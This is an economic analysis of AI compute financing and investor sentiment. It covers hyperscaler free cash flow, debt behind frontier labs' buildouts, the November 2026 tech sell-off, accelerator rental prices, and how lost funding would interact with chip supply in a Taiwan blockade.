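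Lenders charge more when they doubt that a borrower will repay them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan package that finances Google TPUs for Anthropic. The largest part, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent interest, and the chip designer Broadcom covers most losses if Anthropic defaults. A smaller part, which has no such guarantee and is repaid last, pays 8.5 percent. If the $24 billion also carried 8.5 percent interest, Anthropic would owe about $660 million more each year.

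Large cloud companies could keep spending from their cash reserves for a while. A smaller company that borrows for each new data center might have to cancel one as soon as a lender withdrew. An AI developer that runs at a loss needs new money even to keep using the compute it has.

### How much AI depends on outside money

Until recently, the largest buyers of accelerators needed little money from investors. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown by about 23 percent a year since early 2023, while their cash spending on property and equipment had grown by about 70 percent a year. If those trends continued, this spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and the group's free cash flow, the difference between the two, would fall to zero.

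That is roughly what happened. Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the companies' results, gives third-quarter figures for all of them except Oracle, which Epoch AI thought had already crossed by June.

| | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When the trend pointed to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | first quarter of 2027 |
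| Meta | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

The four together were $26 billion short. Alphabet and Meta crossed earlier than their trends implied, though Alphabet's quarter included a $5.2 billion EU fine and extra inventory for TPU sales. Advisor Perspectives (2026) finds that the group of five had already crossed in the second quarter, so Epoch AI's date may have been slightly late.

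One bad quarter doesn't put these companies in danger. All five were still profitable when Epoch AI looked at them, and *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities. But the combined free cash flow of the four companies in the table fell to $62 billion over the previous twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Yicai cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P that a similar group of six companies will have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and recover only around 2029.

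The companies have therefore turned to debt, share sales and leases (FactSet, 2026). Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of shares in June, one of the largest share sales in history, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Days later, Meta's shares fell by 5 percent or more after a report that it might also sell shares.

Frontier developers depend on outsiders even more. Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout, made up of the $34.5 billion for TPUs and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen to $47 billion by then. The lenders and Broadcom want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI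 and others. The TPU deal financed a little over one gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts might require something like $700 billion.

Much of this borrowing relies on guarantees that would be weakest in a Taiwan crisis. Broadcom backs $30 billion of Anthropic's TPU debt. Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion to support its cloud customers, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). Both companies rely on TSMC to make their chips and would lose a large part of their revenue in a blockade. Lenders who relied on these guarantees in case an AI developer got into trouble might find the guarantor in trouble at the same time.

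Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term, but The Information calls capital the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These views fit different borrowers. A developer with fast-growing revenue and backing from Google or Broadcom can borrow at 6 percent, while smaller firms have to pay more or wait. Epoch AI's conclusion also dates from August, before US interest rates rose later that summer.

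### Why AI shares can fall when GDP doesn't

A share price, unlike a year's GDP, depends on what investors expect a company to earn over many years. News about future chip supply can therefore lower share prices immediately, even if every factory keeps running.

In Bloomberg's scenario of heightened tensions, world GDP falls by only 0.2 percent. But if such a period raised investors' estimate of the chance of a blockade in the next few years from 5 to 20 percent, and they expected a blockade to cut the value of AI companies by 60 percent, the companies' prices would fall by about 9 percent without any loss of chips. The added risk would lower investors' valuation from 97 percent to 88 percent of what the companies would be worth with no blockade.

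TSMC's ten largest customers were worth $14 trillion in February 2026, so a 9 percent fall would reduce their value by about $1.3 trillion. The GDP loss in the same scenario is about $220 billion. The $1.3 trillion is a loss of wealth rather than output, but it is much closer to what investors consider when deciding whether to fund a data center. Bloomberg's economists accept that their model may understate this kind of shock.

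### The sell-off of November 2026

A sell-off in the autumn of 2026 partly showed how investors can pull back from AI while the US economy is still growing quickly. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent on November 5, two days after the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent that day, to about 12 percent below its October record.

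Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributes the fall in tech stocks to investors' fears that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction, on top of existing doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending. UBS analysts thought construction pauses could put around 30 percent of the US data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk. The threat was to the supply of data centers two years away. Taiwan wasn't the cause, but a rise in tensions over it would similarly threaten the expected supply of chips.

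The smaller cloud companies were hit hardest, as one would expect if investors were mainly worried about financing. Nebius and CoreWeave had lost half their value or more since October 6, and the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default reached a record high. Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2 to 3 percent that day.

The best figures on companies' spending plans come from just before the fall, so they can't show whether companies changed those plans afterwards. In late October, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald. That was up from at least $640 billion in January and close to July's $720–745 billion. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expected a significant increase, while Meta hadn't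 yet given a figure for that year.

Investors were already objecting to AI spending. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after its results and Alphabet's fell 13 percent (Subhani, 2026, *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*), although disappointing advertising revenue probably contributed to Alphabet's fall.

The evidence from after November 5 is thinner. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes an investor who had cut her forecast of data center spending by 2030 from $7 trillion to $3–4 trillion, but this was her own estimate, not a company's budget. CoreWeave told investors that it had sold most of its capacity through 2027 and planned to borrow at least $4 billion more. Its shares rose about 31 percent in a week. Microsoft was reportedly tightening its oversight of some projects by smaller cloud companies, which could lead to cancellations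 later.

So there is no clear sign that the fall reduced orders within a month, but this is weak evidence about a longer slump. The largest companies normally revise their plans when they report results, next in early 2027, and on December 4 the Nasdaq was still slightly below its November 5 close.

### What happened in 2020 and 2022

Two earlier years show more clearly that AI funding can move differently from GDP. World GDP fell in 2020, when the pandemic began, and grew in 2022, when central banks raised interest rates sharply. The capital spending figures below come from the cash flow statements of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta and exclude leases. The venture funding figures come from Crunchbase.

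| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | about −3% | about +3.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite over the year | +44% | −33% |
| World venture funding | about +4% | −35% |
| Capital spending by the four companies | $95 billion (+38%) | $151 billion (+19%) |
| Their capital spending in the following year | +34% | −3% |

Forecasters had expected world GDP to grow by a little over 3 percent in 2020, but it ended up about 6 percent below their forecast, a slightly larger loss than Bloomberg estimates for a blockade. Yet technology shares ended the year far higher, and the four companies spent more than ever. A good part of the increase went to Amazon's warehouses, and the other three raised their spending by only about 5 percent, but the deep recession didn't stop them from investing.

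In 2022, technology investors did badly even though the world economy did fine. Capital spending still rose that year because companies had already ordered buildings and equipment. The investors' losses affected spending in 2023, mainly at Amazon and Meta. Amazon, whose free cash flow had been negative in 2022, cut its capital spending by 17 percent. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a day after it announced plans to spend $34–39 billion in 2023, and it ended up spending about $28 billion.

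Frontier AI escaped most of the damage. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, and it raised its capital spending by more than 40 percent that year. Investors became more selective, but the success of ChatGPT gave them a reason to keep funding frontier AI.

A Taiwan crisis could combine a recession like that of 2020 with tight funding like that of 2022. In 2020, central banks cut interest rates to near zero, which helped technology shares recover within months. A chip shortage would raise prices, so central banks might be reluctant to do the same.

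A fall like that of 2022 would probably affect data center orders sooner today, because the four companies' operations now bring in less cash relative to what they spend on property and equipment. In 2022, operations brought in about 1.8 times that spending, but in the third quarter of 2026 they brought in less than that spending.

### Owners gain from scarcity

Some AI companies would keep or gain value in a blockade. A cloud company earns money from the accelerators it has and expects to earn more from those it will buy later. A blockade would remove much of that future income but could raise what the company earns from its existing accelerators, because customers would compete for a fixed number of them.

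Accelerator owners can gain a lot when rents rise because running costs barely change. If an accelerator rents for $4 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, its owner keeps $3. Doubling the rent to $8 would leave the owner with $7, 2.3 times as much. Nvidia would benefit much less, since it sells most of its chips instead of renting them out.

Rental prices in 2026 show the effect on a small scale. Internetua's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives two indexes for Nvidia's B200. In the three months to early December, the hourly rental price rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in one index and from $5.52 to $6.62 in the other. AI share prices fell in the November sell-off, during the same three months that customers were paying more to rent AI chips.

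Some older chips became more expensive too. CoreWeave's prices for chips from Nvidia's two previous generations rose by 30 to 50 percent in one quarter. The television host Jim Cramer, citing CoreWeave's chief executive, said the company would soon earn more on its four-year-old chips than in any year since it bought them. Oracle renewed expiring contracts at a 20 percent premium. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that H100s can still be the best value for training, which keeps demand high.

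Other evidence points the other way. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices at 75 providers. The median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Over the same period, it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. The mix of offers changes from month to month, and advertised prices can differ a lot from what large customers pay. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers see startups trying to get rid of capacity. Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) reports that Anthropic has handed back chips it rented from SpaceX, and that SpaceX cut its price for Blackwell accelerators from $15.50 to about $11 an hour.

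Even the reduced SpaceX price is above both B200 indexes, so the drop looks more like a correction than a collapse. New US limits on serving Chinese customers have also freed some capacity. An executive quoted by Internetua estimates the freed capacity at perhaps one gigawatt and doesn't expect it to cause a glut.

All this happened while the supply of accelerators was growing fast. If supply stopped, rents would probably rise much further, unless the recession destroyed demand or governments capped prices. How well developers did would then depend heavily on their contracts. Anthropic has a five-year lease on its TPUs with predictable payments, so its compute would stay cheap while the market price rose. A new company would have no chips or lease, and few investors would be willing to fund it.

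Developers also need to pass the higher cost on to customers, which they generally couldn't do in 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, finds that accelerator rents rose during the year while the price of AI tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, fell. In a blockade, a lack of new capacity might push token prices up as well, and developers with secure leases could become profitable sooner than they planned.

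### When lost funding matters

For companies that want to expand, the binding constraint is either chips or money:

accelerators bought = the smaller of (accelerators available, funding ÷ price)

In the earlier example, buyers planned to add 150 units to a compute stock of 100, bringing it to 250 in a year. A blockade leaves only 15 units for sale, and frightened investors cut funding by 40 percent, which leaves enough to buy 90 units at the old price. Buyers still get all 15 units, as they would have if investors had stayed calm, but they bid the price up less.

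Microsoft planned about $50 billion of capital spending in its third quarter but spent about $45 billion, because some capacity arrived late. A blockade would cause a much larger drop of the same kind, and an observer who looked only at the spending might wrongly blame investors.

If TPU deliveries stopped, Anthropic wouldn't have to borrow for machines it didn't have, because lenders release its TPU loans in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. The data centers are a bigger problem because lenders have already paid for construction, and the operator starts paying rent as each building is ready. Rent might be due on buildings with few accelerators inside, and Google would cover part of any default.

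Funding matters more once the factories restart. Without the crisis, buyers would have added 375 units in the second year, taking the stock from 250 to 625. The next table shows what happens after a year without new chips, assuming accelerators cost the same as before the crisis.

| Factories | Funding | Available | Affordable | Bought | Shortfall after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| back on their old trend | as planned | 375 | 375 | 375 | 24% |
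| back on their old trend | 40% below plan | 375 | 225 | 225 | 48% |
| back at pre-crisis output | 40% below plan | 150 | 225 | 150 | 60% |

In the second row, lost funding doubles the shortfall and puts compute about five months further behind. It makes no difference in the third row, because buyers can still afford every chip the factories make. Investors would therefore slow the recovery only if factories recovered faster than investor confidence. That could easily happen after a short blockade that left the fabs undamaged, but if a war destroyed the fabs, chip supply would probably limit compute more than funding would for years.

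Lost funding could slow frontier AI progress even while no new chips are available. A developer that ran out of money would have to give up its leased accelerators. Someone else would use them, so the world's compute stock wouldn't shrink, but a leading research team might break up.

A loss of AI funding could also delay new factories. TSMC and Amkor decide what to build years ahead, based partly on what customers promise to buy, and Nvidia is helping to pay for Amkor's Arizona plant in advance. If investors abandoned AI in the first year of a blockade, those promises would become less credible, and packaging companies might postpone the plants that could replace Taiwan's. Unless governments filled the gap with public money, fewer chips could be for sale in the third year, even if the loss of funding had not affected chip purchases in the first.
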